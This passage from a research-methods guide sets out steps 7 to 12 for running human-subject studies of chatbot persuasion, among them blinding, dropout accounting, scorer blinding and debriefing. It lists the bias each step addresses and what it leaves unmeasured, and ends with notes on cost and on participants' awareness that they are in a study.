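| 7. Keep group assignments from the chatbot's server and from any human persuaders | Experimenter expectancy effects during contact | What participants reveal in conversation |
| 8. Record the main answers before asking about guesses or suspicions | Questions that put ideas into people's heads | Ideas that people already had |
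| 9. Count dropouts in each group, and keep people who guessed the hypothesis | Bias from losing different people in each group | The opinions of people who left |
| 10. Hide the conditions from scorers and analysts, and test whether scorers can guess them | Biased scoring and analysis | Texts that reveal their own source |
| 11. Ask again later in a survey that looks unrelated | Politeness and the wish to seem consistent | People who recognise the survey or don't return |
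| 12. Debrief participants, then publish the advert, consent form, instructions and questions | Differences in framing that readers can't see | How each participant understood the words |

Most of these steps cost little, but the fourth is expensive because measuring a small difference between frames may take thousands of people. A team that can't afford this could test the frame once in a large study and reuse the same wording in smaller ones, although the result might not hold for a different AI or topic.

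Even if a team follows every step, its judges will know they are in a study and will usually be paid for their attention. This is true under both frames in step 4, so comparing them can't show how much it affects the results.
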